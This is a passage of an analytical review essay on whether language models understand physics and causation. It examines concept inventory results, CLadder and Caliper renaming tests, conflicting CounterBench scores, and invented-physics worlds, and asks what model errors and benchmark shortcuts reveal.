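If the questions are independent, four right answers in a row give factors of about 8,100 for the student and 13 for the machine, so the same marks are much weaker evidence of understanding for the machine. The score can also be too low, because a machine that understands force will still lose marks if it misreads the drawings.

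*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that test designers calibrate their tests to a particular human population, so a machine's score has no established meaning until someone validates the test on machines. Validating a concept inventory on machines means finding out what kinds of mistakes they make.

### Early errors that looked like students' errors

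At first, AI systems seemed to make much the same mistakes as students. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023), ChatGPT correctly answered 18 of the 30 questions on the Force Concept Inventory. Some of its errors were familiar to physics teachers. In its answers, a pushed object immediately moved in the direction of the push, regardless of its earlier motion, and returned to that motion when the push ended.

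West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, report that GPT-4 scored over 80% in another early study. They also cite an observation that the chatbot's wrong answers often matched common student misconceptions. The version of GPT-4 in these tests accepted only text, so researchers had to describe the inventory's pictures in words, as in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023).

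A larger comparison partly supports the resemblance between models' mistakes and students'. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave open language models 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, on six subjects. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The probabilities that models gave to the wrong options correlated only moderately with the shares of students who chose them (0.28 to 0.37 when the models answered by letter).

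A student and an AI system can choose the same wrong option without sharing a misconception. For example, a hurried student and a model that relies on word associations could both choose an option because it repeats a striking phrase from the question.

### Pictures, languages and repeated answers

Once models could take images, researchers began to give them the same pages that students see. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 54 physics inventories in 35 languages, submitting a screenshot of each question three times. GPT-4o averaged 71% in English. In 69% of the possible comparisons, it beat the published averages of undergraduates who had taken a course.

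GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of text-only questions, 79% of questions with a picture it didn't need, and 49% of questions with a picture it did need. On the Force Concept Inventory, it scored 74% in Portuguese but 20% in Punjabi, which is what guessing would give. A physicist who couldn't read Punjabi would score about the same, so the 20% is evidence of how well GPT-4o reads Punjabi rather than how well it understands physics.

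GPT-4o's errors were also very regular. When it got a question wrong all three times, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from random choice among the four wrong options. This shows that its answers were stable, but not that it had a misconception, because a model that misread a diagram the same way every time would be just as stable. The evidence for misconceptions in students is that they choose the same kind of option on different questions.

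GPT-5.1's results show how little an average score can reveal. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave it screenshots of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, 100 times each, and let it reply only with a letter. It was right 76% of the time, close to the 77% average of the Harvard class mentioned earlier. But it got 11 questions right every time, each of three others right 98 times out of 100, and another three wrong every time. On two of the three it always got wrong, it gave the same answer in all 100 attempts.

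Deutsch and Oca also showed 38 engineering students a wrong solution that GPT-5.1 had given to a mechanics question, and 36 of them rejected it. Judging a solution is a different task from choosing an answer, but the question clearly would not baffle most students.

### The same physics in a new setting

The Force Concept Inventory dates from 1992, and language models have probably seen many of its questions during training. Researchers can check for memorisation by writing new questions that need the same physics but describe a different situation. For example, a question about two balls dropped from a roof could become one about two suitcases falling from a balcony. A model that had memorised the original question should do worse on the new one.

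The 2023 test of ChatGPT included a check of this kind on only one question. In *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*, Reid and Galloway first repeated Kortemeyer and colleagues' test and got the same score for GPT-4o, 69%, while ChatGPT-5.2 scored 86%. For the same kind of check, they then wrote new versions of five questions that had no diagrams. They conclude that newer systems generally do better and are almost flawless on basic introductory physics, though a system sometimes reported 99% confidence on a question it never got right.

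Five questions are too few to settle much. Leaving out diagrams also removes what seems to be the main cause of errors, so a test like this is better for checking whether models memorised the wording than for learning how they fail. The new setting means a model can't pass by remembering the questions, but it could still pass by recalling a general rule, such as that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate.

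### Twenty-one unpublished questions

Tufino and colleagues went further and used an entire inventory, the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, that could not have been in the models' training data. Neither its questions nor its answers had appeared online when the team tested the models in December 2025 and early January 2026. The inventory has 21 questions about how motion looks to observers who are themselves moving. For instance, a passenger on a smoothly moving train sees a dropped ball fall straight down, while someone on the platform sees it follow a curve. Researchers at the University of Trento had developed the test with student interviews, expert review and pilot studies, and had given it to 267 first-year physics students after they were taught the subject.

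The team gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, for 1,890 responses. The models saw screenshots, many with hand-drawn pictures. They had to describe the picture, reason through the physics and then choose an answer. Coders marked whether the description and the physics were each right, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. Two coders agreed on 538 of 540 decisions in a trial batch, and one of them then coded most of the rest alone.

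| | Average score | Questions right every time | Questions right less than half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 62% | | |

GPT-5.2's 73% isn't fairly comparable with the Gemini scores, because both Gemini models reasoned before answering and GPT-5.2 did not. The team had turned its reasoning off because OpenAI doesn't otherwise let users fix the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary.

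A question could be easy for students and hard for a model, or the reverse. About 84% of students correctly answered a question about a drone and a boat, while GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 30 attempts. Only about 31% of students could say how a pendulum moves in free fall, but both Gemini models were right every time.

### A wrong option with a different meaning

In the drone question, the drone flies at right angles to the boat's path, and students have to say how its speed looks to Alice, who is moving with the boat. If $d$ is the drone's speed, $b$ the boat's speed and $\theta$ the angle between their paths, the speed that Alice sees is

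$$\sqrt{d^2 + b^2 - 2db\cos\theta}$$

At a right angle the last term is zero, so the answer is always greater than $d$. GPT-5.2 chose the option that one can't tell without knowing the speeds. A teacher would reasonably conclude that a student who chose it didn't understand how velocities combine. But GPT-5.2 had described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. In that case the last term isn't zero and the result can be larger or smaller than $d$, so GPT-5.2's answer was correct for the motion it had described, though that wasn't the motion in the question.

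Most of the failures came from misread images, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers and most of Gemini 3 Pro's. Only one question, about the surface of water in a container sliding down a rough slope, was hard for all three models, which scored 57%, 33% and 3%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 when it had made errors in physics. Its score on the pendulum question rose from 60% to 100%, but its score on the drone question barely changed.

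The wording of questions also affected scores. The first English version of one question used "comoving" for a reference frame fixed to an object, and GPT-5.2 answered it correctly in one of 30 attempts. It often interpreted the word in a specialised sense from some treatments of special relativity, where the frame matches the object's speed only for an instant. It scored 80% when "attached" replaced "comoving". Students found the question easy in the original Italian.

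Models sometimes misread an image and still answered correctly. On a similar question about water on a smooth slope, Gemini 3 Pro misdescribed the pictures in 25 of 30 attempts but was right every time, because the mistake affected only one of the wrong options. GPT-5.2's only correct answer about the rough slope came from reasoning that the water's surface would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible. A concept inventory normally records only the letter chosen, so both models' answers would have counted as understanding.

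### Where the models' errors and the students' errors differ

There were 11 questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong at least once with reasoning off. This is its most common wrong option on each, next to the students':

| Question | GPT-5.2 | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (drone and boat) | C, 100% | B, 9% |
| 15 (smooth slope) | E, 93% | A, 30% |
| 16 (rough slope) | A, 70% | C, 24% |
| 21 (orbits) | D, 57% | A, 10% |
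| 20 | B, 47% | A, 42% |
| 17 (pendulum) | B, 40% | A, 27% |
| 2 | D, 23% | A, 15% |
| 1 ("attached" wording) | B, 20% | B, 13% |
| 10 | A, 17% | A, 12% |
| 6 (apple and train) | B, 13% | B, 43% |
| 13 | B, 3% | B, 24% |

GPT-5.2's most common wrong option matches the students' on only four questions, the four where it chose that option least often. On the questions it failed badly, its most common wrong option differed from theirs. Tufino and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about how models work from single questions, partly because the students answered in Italian and the models in English.

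Their firmest statistical result is that the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. They measured this with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and rises as answers spread out:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to option $i$. Entropy was reliably lower for all three models across the 21 questions.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that nearly always answers correctly will have low entropy whatever mistakes it makes. Also, the 267 students answered once each, while each model answered the same question 30 times. One student who answered 30 times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, might be just as repetitive. A fairer test would compare a class of students with many different models. The three models here give only a hint of what that would show. On the drone question, C was the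 most common wrong answer for all three, though Gemini 3 Flash chose it in only 7% of attempts.

The mismatch in the table is therefore better evidence than the concentration is that models make different errors from students. It doesn't contradict the earlier signs of student-like errors, because the early ChatGPT tests used words in place of pictures and some of the models tested knew much less physics. A model that lacks the physics may fall back on the same everyday associations as a student, while the errors of one that knows the physics come mostly from misreading the pictures.

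### What success on new questions supports

All three models were right almost every time on 11 of the 21 questions. They can't have remembered the answers, so the simplest objection to AI scores on concept inventories, that the models have seen the test, doesn't apply here. GPT-5.2's mistake about the drone also counts in its favour, because it started from a false picture and drew the conclusion that follows from it, much as a person with a working model of relative motion would.

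The physics was not new, however. Textbooks have explained relative motion with trains and boats for generations, and Tufino and colleagues accept that familiarity with similar problems may have contributed to the high scores. People who think that models repeat causal statements could say that the models matched each question to a standard example. That explanation is less plausible for a new drawing than for a published question, but the results don't exclude it.

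One of GPT-5.2's errors fits the view that models hold many local rules. The question was about an apple falling from a tree, as seen from an accelerating train. GPT-5.2 correctly explained why the apple would seem to move in a straight line at a steadily increasing speed. It then added that the apple was a projectile, so its path must be a parabola, and chose that option. It had followed a rule that is usually true instead of the result it had just worked out. This happened in only one of 30 attempts, and 43% of the students chose the same option, so the error shouldn't be treated as peculiar to machines.

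None of these tests measures whether a model connects its causal knowledge. A single choice usually depends on one or two relationships, and a model can get it right with a rule that applies only to that case. Tufino and colleagues had written reasoning from every attempt, which gives much more information than a letter, but they graded whether the physics was correct, not how many links the model had joined. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* criticizes studies of AI systems for almost always reporting accuracy alone, without checking whether answers stay the same when testers repeat or vary the question. The relativity study repeated its questions, but none of them changed one cause in a scenario and asked what else would change.

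### Tests that AI systems have yet to take

The ACORNS questions, which call for the same evolutionary explanation about different organisms, come closer to this. Language models have scored students' answers to them, but nobody appears to have published a study testing whether an AI system's own answers are consistent across organisms. The same goes for generative questions like Vosniadou's about the edge of the earth.

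Either test would need changes before being used on an AI system. Explanations of natural selection are so common in textbooks that a current model would probably give the standard one for a cactus, a snail or a penguin. Vosniadou's questions were new to the children, but widely cited papers now include both the questions and the children's replies.

Test designers could also build inventories from the mistakes that AI systems make. The designers of student inventories began with interviews and open questions, then turned the common errors into wrong options. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the first step for AI systems by listing 51 misconceptions about software security, drawn from language models' errors. Such a list may go out of date sooner than one made for students. New students still arrive believing in impetus, more than 30 years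 after the Force Concept Inventory came out. Google released the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues tested and withdrew it less than four months later.

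## Whether success survives when familiar wording and key information are removed

Researchers can change the wording of a question, or delete a fact that the answer depends on, and see how much an AI system's score falls. This is easier when a computer program writes the test, because the program also calculates the right answer to each new version. Concept inventories are hard to alter because each new version needs checking with students.

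CLadder, released in 2023, is the best-known test of this kind for causal reasoning. Its program selects a causal graph, a matching story and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer to a causal question about them, and turns the result into English. The published set has 10,112 yes-or-no questions across Pearl's three levels.

### A question from CLadder

One CLadder question, which Yu and Zhou reproduce, is about patients whom doctors may assign to a drug treatment. Not everyone follows the assignment:

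| | Have freckles | Take the drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not assigned | 30% | 18% |
| Assigned | 29% | 59% |

Would taking the drugs increase the chance of freckles? Comparing people who take the drugs with people who don't could mislead, because an unobserved factor may affect both drug-taking and freckles. The assignment gets round this problem, since it affects freckles only through the drugs:

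assignment → drug-taking → freckles

Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers freckles by one. If the drugs have the same average effect on everyone, that effect is

$$\frac{0.29 - 0.30}{0.59 - 0.18} = \frac{-0.01}{0.41} \approx -0.02$$

Taking the drugs lowers the chance of freckles by about two percentage points, so the answer is no.

Vamosi (2026) explains in *CRAwDAD* that some CLadder questions use ordinary causes and effects, while others deliberately swap in an unrelated variable, such as ear shape as a cause of tar in the lungs. A third group uses invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". A system that only repeats familiar causal statements should do worse on questions with unrelated variables or invented words.

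In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of the CLadder questions correctly, or 70% when instructed to work through a causal analysis step by step. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 9,866 new questions generated with CLadder's program. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, GPT-5.6 Sol 94% and GPT-5.5 95%. Three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on a sample of 100 of the published questions.

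### Replacing "smoking" with X1

Yu and Zhou's Caliper test replaces variable names with codes, so "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. The graph and the probabilities stay the same, so a system that reasons from them should give the same answers.

They tried this on CLadder and on two sets of multiple-choice questions without causal graphs, CRASS and e-CARE. CRASS has 274 questions about what would have happened in everyday situations, and e-CARE covers everyday causes and effects. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, which for CLadder includes only questions about interventions.

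| | Original | With codes | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller models, CLadder | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Smaller models, CRASS | 74.8 | 47.8 | 27.0 |
| Smaller models, e-CARE | 68.3 | 57.2 | 11.1 |
| Larger models, CLadder | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| Larger models, CRASS | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 |
| Larger models, e-CARE | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 |

There were five smaller models and nine larger ones. The smaller models' averages on CRASS and e-CARE exclude one model that always gave the same answer.

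On CLadder, scores dropped most, by 10.7 points, on questions of the form "will X increase the chance of Y?", which ask about the kind of causal claim people most often write down. Scores fell 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but rose on stories about water. When Yu and Zhou replaced CLadder's invented words with codes, the average drop was almost exactly zero.

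The parrot view predicts this pattern. Familiar names helped the models, and replacing names that were already meaningless made almost no difference. But the near-zero result is limited evidence, because the models were already close to guessing on the invented words and their accuracy had little room to fall. Yu and Zhou also take this result as a sign that awkward wording didn't cause the other drops, but awkward wording could do harm without lowering accuracy that is already near chance.

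The replacements are sometimes inconsistent. In a question about coffee and alarms, the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the statistics were still about people who "drink coffee" while the question asked about the effect of "X2 coffee". In the freckles question as Yu and Zhou print it, freckles become X3 in the statistics, but the question asks about X2. These are two of the three examples they give of a model answering incorrectly after the change, and a careful person could have answered either one incorrectly too.

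CRASS and e-CARE have a bigger problem, because their questions don't state a causal graph and a reader needs the names to answer them. An invented question in the same style might read, "Days of rain soaked the hills. Which rose, the river or the rent?" With every noun replaced, it becomes "X1 of X2 soaked the X3. Which rose, the X4 or the X5?", which nobody could answer by reasoning. The large drops on these two sets show that the models use what they know about the things named, as people do. Only the CLadder result bears on whether the models can follow causal links stated in the question.

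### Answers without written reasoning

In Caliper's main test, the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The freckles question takes two subtractions and a division, and many people would get it wrong if they had to reply immediately.

Yu and Zhou also asked the five smaller models to reason in four steps, but limited each reply to 256 tokens, or pieces of words. Nearly half the replies contained no usable answer. Showing the models five solved questions worked better for one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, which then got 72% of the coded questions right, compared with 64% of the original questions without the examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 3.2 points lower on CLadder when codes replaced the names. This drop was about half the average for the larger models, but about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's replies were unusable.

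Other results suggest that familiar names matter very little once a model reasons first. These are scores on the three versions of CLadder, from Vamosi for the first two models and Clarke and colleagues for GPT-5.5:

| Reasoning model | Ordinary names | One unrelated variable | Invented words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 77.6% | 79.4% | 77.2% |
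| GPT-5.5 | 94.2–94.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

Vamosi gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 some help in the instructions, which listed the steps of a causal analysis and warned that answers might go against common sense. All three models may also have seen the published questions in training. Even so, a system that depended on knowing about smoking and cancer could hardly do as well with names like "zory" and "gwet", so any shortcut these models use must rely on something other than the names.

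### Patterns that the program leaves behind

Clarke and colleagues looked for such a shortcut in CLadder's program. Newly written questions can't be in a model's training data, but they come from the same templates as the published ones, so a model could have learned the templates' patterns.

One pattern in the questions is the order of the numbers. In many questions about interventions, the first two probabilities are the chances of the outcome without and with the supposed cause. A system can compare them, check whether the question uses the word "increase" or "decrease", and ignore the rest. Some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but the first two are nearly always enough to get the answer. The same method works on the freckles question, where the answer is no because the second number, 29%, is lower than the first, 30%.

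Another habit concerns colliders, where two causes share an effect. In an example from Vamosi, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, so explaining away makes the two negatively correlated among those admitted. Talent still doesn't affect how hard these students work. When a CLadder question asks whether one such cause affects the other, the answer is always no, or always yes if the question asks whether it does *not*.

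To test how well a system could score by relying on such habits, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees. They gave it the length of each question, a few of the numbers and how they compare, and whether certain phrases appeared. It had no access to the causal graph, yet it scored 87% on questions it had not trained on, which was higher than GPT-5.5 scored without reasoning.

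Four small language models also learned the patterns quickly. They initially scored between 52% and 64%, but all passed 80% after training on 2,000 published questions with answers, and 94% after 16,000. CLadder has been public since 2023 and many copies exist online, so the developers of later models could easily have included it in their training data. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

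A high score on CLadder therefore doesn't establish that a system reasons about causes. Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that the leading models have most likely learned the program's patterns. Their own results by type of question give reasons to doubt this:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
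| Average effect of an intervention | 97% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Colliders | 100% | 57% | 95% | 70% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 49% | 70% | 94% | 93% |
| All types | 87% | 81% | 95% | 94% |

The collider questions have the simplest pattern, since the phrasing alone gives the answer. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do very well on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% wrong, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 41% wrong. On counterfactuals in which fixed rules determine every outcome, the random forest did no better than chance, while the three GPT models got between 89% and 94% right when they reasoned first. The models may have learned subtler patterns that the random forest missed, but the patterns Clarke and colleagues describe can't explain those counterfactual scores.

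### Deleting the graph

Each CLadder question starts with background and a description of the causal graph. In the most direct part of the study, Clarke and colleagues tested five frontier models with the background, the graph description, or both removed. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

One might expect a much bigger fall from models that reason from the graph, but only if the graph often changes the answer. About a quarter of the questions ask only how likely something is or how two things are correlated, and these can be answered from the probabilities alone. For questions about interventions, a sensible person without the graph would probably assume that no hidden factor was distorting the figures, and compare the chances of the outcome with and without the cause. In CLadder, that assumption nearly always gives the right answer.

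In the example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug looked good in hospital records because doctors tended to give it to the patients it helped. A reasoner without the graph would wrongly recommend the drug, while the graph would give it reason to be suspicious. If a test contained many questions like that, deleting the graph should sharply lower the score of any reasoner that had been using it. CLadder seems to contain few such questions, so the small fall in scores reflects the questions as much as the models.

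The models could also have guessed the missing graph, because Clarke and colleagues wrote their new questions with ordinary names. A model that reads about talent, effort and college admission can guess which way the causal arrows point. Deleting the graph from questions with invented words would have prevented this, but the researchers didn't combine the two changes.

### Deleting the numbers

Clarke and colleagues then made the answers impossible to calculate by deleting the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above the 50% they expected from guessing.

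A good guesser can beat 50%, however, even with a number missing. Suppose a question gives the chance of an outcome with treatment as 90% but leaves out the chance without it. The missing number is probably lower, so "the treatment increases the chance" is a good bet. If both chances could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and $p$ is the one that remains, the best guess is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. On average that comes to

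$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\, 1-p)\, dp = 0.75$$

That is 25 points above chance without any shortcut. CLadder doesn't select its numbers this way, so the true figure will differ, but 50% is too low a baseline for the questions missing a single number.

Some questions can still be answered after all the numbers are removed. The collider questions never required numbers. In many of the other stories, common sense suggests which way the effect should go, and the program's settings often match it. A system that uses general knowledge when the data are missing is doing what most people would do. It should also say that it is guessing, but the yes-or-no format doesn't allow that.

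Clarke and colleagues removed one token at a time from individual questions and asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. It always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time, but removing any one of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%.

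Sensible guessing can't explain that. A reasoner who can work out a probability should not need the word "hard". But GPT-5.2 almost certainly answered these tests without reasoning first, since it got 99% of questions of this type right when it reasoned and 75% when it didn't. The results are good evidence that its immediate answers depend on accidents of wording, as Caliper also suggests, but not that its reasoned answers do.

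### Two sets of scores for the same test

Clarke and colleagues finally argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions about variables with made-up names. Every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning made no difference. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%.

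If these scores are right, they are strong evidence against causal reasoning in the leading models. But two months earlier, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, had reported very different results on CounterBench:

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Clarke and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 51.9% (50.3% with reasoning) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.7% | |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.0% | |
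| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.7% | |

A gap of more than 30 points for the same model is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on Clarke and colleagues' 1,200 questions is under three points. Older models can also do well on CounterBench when they use CoIn, a step-by-step method published with it, which reached 93%.

The two teams may have asked the questions differently. Clarke and colleagues told the commercial models to reply with one word, which could explain the low scores of models that answered at once but is less convincing for models that reasoned first. GPT-3.5 and a reasoning model released years later also both scored almost exactly 50%, which is odd. If half the right answers were yes, a model would get that score by giving the same answer to every question, or if the researchers had matched its replies to the wrong questions.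 No one has publicly checked either possibility. Until someone reruns both versions side by side, the near-chance scores are weak evidence that the models can't reason about counterfactuals.

The random forest's 79% is also hard to reconcile with the main argument. If the leading models did well on CLadder by using the same patterns as the random forest, those patterns should have helped them on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't seem to rely on the same features.

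### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Deleting information that the reasoning needs is still a useful test. If the score doesn't fall, the system may not have been using that information, but the tester has to rule out other explanations. This requires deleting a fact that changes the answer, using names that give no clue to what is missing, and comparing the new score with what a good guesser would get. Allowing "can't tell" as an answer would also help, since a system that had been using the missing fact should choose it often.

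Changing the fact avoids some of these problems, because the altered question has its own right answer. Suppose the tester swaps the two drug-taking figures in the freckles question, so that 59% of unassigned patients take the drugs and only 18% of assigned patients do. Assignment now lowers drug-taking, and freckles fall with it, so the drugs must raise the chance of freckles. The answer changes from no to yes, although the freckle figures are unchanged.

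| Change to the question | System that follows the stated links | System that compares the first two numbers | System that relies on familiar ideas about drugs and freckles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the names with codes | Still no | Still no | May change |
| Delete the figures for drug-taking | Can't tell, but would guess no | Still no | Still no |
| Swap the figures for drug-taking | Changes to yes | Still no | Still no |

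The deletion does not distinguish the three systems when they must answer yes or no, because anyone would expect patients to be more likely to take drugs that doctors assigned to them. The swap, however, identifies the system that follows the links.

CLadder already contains at least one question of this kind. Yu and Zhou print one in which people assigned to a treatment are more likely to have low cholesterol (76% against 71%) but much less likely to have a sister (8% against 48%). The question is whether having a sister would increase the chance of low cholesterol. Someone who compared only the cholesterol figures would answer yes, but the correct answer is no, because the two chances change in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-14B answered no with 99% confidence. It may have done the calculation or rejected the idea as implausible. When codes replaced the variable names, it switched to yes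 with 55% confidence, so its first answer probably depended on how implausible the idea sounded.

Deleting information has almost the opposite meaning when the system learned about the causes in training. Suppose a tester describes how burning fuel releases carbon dioxide, leaves out the fact that carbon dioxide traps heat, and asks whether capturing it would reduce warming. A system that answers correctly may have supplied the missing link itself, as someone with an integrated causal model of the climate would, or it may have remembered the answer. The tester would therefore need a question that nobody has written about.

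## Whether models can build a causal account of an unfamiliar world

Several teams have invented worlds with their own physical laws and tested whether language models can work out those laws from evidence. Because nobody had written about these worlds, the models can't recall the right answers, but they can still wrongly apply the physics of the real world.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds. Each trial had four stages:

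1. Induction: the model reads 10 or 12 plain descriptions of what happens in the world and proposes rules that explain them.
2. Formulation: it restates the rules precisely, with definitions and limits.
3. Prediction: it applies the rules to five new situations.
4. Review: it looks back over its earlier answers for mistakes.

Every stage ran in a fresh session, where the model saw the text of its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Each model attempted each world five times. To pass a trial, it had to succeed at the first three stages, and in two of the worlds its rules also had to form an organised set without repetition. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy" from the induction stage, and a model failed if it used one, even to deny that the idea applied.

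### A world where force sets speed

Under Newton's second law, $F = ma$, a steady force makes an object go faster and faster. In Zhang's simplest world, $F = mv$, so a steady force produces a steady speed.

In real physics, a block with a mass of 2 pushed by a constant force of 6, in suitable units and without friction, gains 3 units of speed every second. It travels 150 units of distance in 10 seconds and 600 in 20. In the invented world, where force equals mass times velocity, the same block moves at a speed of 3 from the start and travels 30 units in 10 seconds and 60 in 20. When the push ends, it stops immediately instead of continuing to move as it would in real physics. Objects also fall at a constant speed instead of accelerating. If an object's weight is $mg$, then $mg = mv$, so the mass cancels and every object falls at the same speed.

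Nobody told the models that $F = mv$. They read, for instance, that a block "halts where it is" when a hand stops pulling it. Three of the five new situations called for a number:

| Question | Invented world | Real physics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far does a steadily pushed block go in 20 seconds, compared with 10? | 2 times as far | 4 times as far |
| How long does a stone take to fall from a tower twice as tall? | 2 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
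| How long does a block twice as heavy take to cover the same distance under the same push? | 2 times as long | 1.4 times as long |

Real physics gives the right direction every time, so only the size of the predicted change shows which law a model used. The models got all 45 of these predictions right.

They still failed most of the trials:

| Trials passed | $F = mv$ | Aristotelian mechanics | Decay World |
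| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All three | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All three, ignoring how well they organised the rules | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the $F = mv$ world, GPT-5.5 failed three trials, all because its rules were badly organised. Claude failed two trials because it dropped or distorted a correct rule when restating it. Gemini failed at induction four times, which Zhang attributes to a return to $F = ma$. But in three of those trials Gemini then made every prediction correctly, which a system reasoning from $F = ma$ could not have done. Some of Gemini's failures may instead have come from a banned word or a missing rule.

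The Aristotelian world comes from a real historical theory, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones, flames rise by nature, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Textbooks mostly mention these ideas to correct them, so a model has to set the corrections aside. Zhang's marking also seems to require some knowledge of Aristotle. In one trial, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber with no air, and was marked wrong because Aristotle held that a vacuum can't exist. The observations didn't mention a vacuum, but they did include a pebble falling faster through air than through honey, so Claude's prediction was a reasonable inference from them.

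### Right direction, wrong ratio

Decay World has a single rule: the quantity an observer measures shrinks by 1% every second, whether the object is swinging, hot, spinning or in orbit. Friction and the other usual causes of slowing are absent. Three of the ten observations contain enough numbers to work out the rate. A spring's swing shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, sealed water cools from 353 K to 319 K in 10 seconds, and a top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds:

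$$\left(\tfrac{3.7}{10}\right)^{1/100} \approx \left(\tfrac{319}{353}\right)^{1/10} \approx \left(\tfrac{60.5}{100}\right)^{1/50} \approx 0.99$$

Eight of the 15 trials failed at induction, most often (in four trials) because the model did not propose one rate for everything. Models could describe the cooling water and the slowing top separately without connecting them.

At the prediction stage, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They got 37 right, and in the other 23 they had the right direction but the wrong ratio. They never got the direction wrong. According to Zhang, the usual mistake was to assume that energy was the thing decaying and to work out the measured quantity from it. The energy of a spinning wheel depends on the square of its speed, so if the energy falls by 1% a second, the speed falls by only about 0.5%. For a wheel that starts at 200 radians per second, the two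 methods give very different answers after 100 seconds:

$$\text{Decay World: } 200 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 73 \qquad\qquad \text{energy: } 200 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 121$$

The models accepted that everything decays, but often used familiar physics to calculate how much. Children make the same kind of mistake when they learn that the earth is round but still answer unfamiliar questions as if it were flat. The models, however, fell back on correct science rather than a false belief. *QuantiPhy* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ChatGPT-5.1, which had to measure moving objects in videos. When given unrealistic physical values, it tended to ignore them and rely on real-world knowledge.

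The perfect record on direction is less impressive because the observations had already described a decline in all four kinds of system. The models made their predictions from their own earlier rules, so sound reasoning from a faulty rule could produce a wrong ratio without any return to real physics. A model passed both induction and formulation but then failed at prediction in only three trials. Those are the clearest cases of a model having the right rule and not using it. In another trial, Gemini failed the first two stages but got every prediction right.

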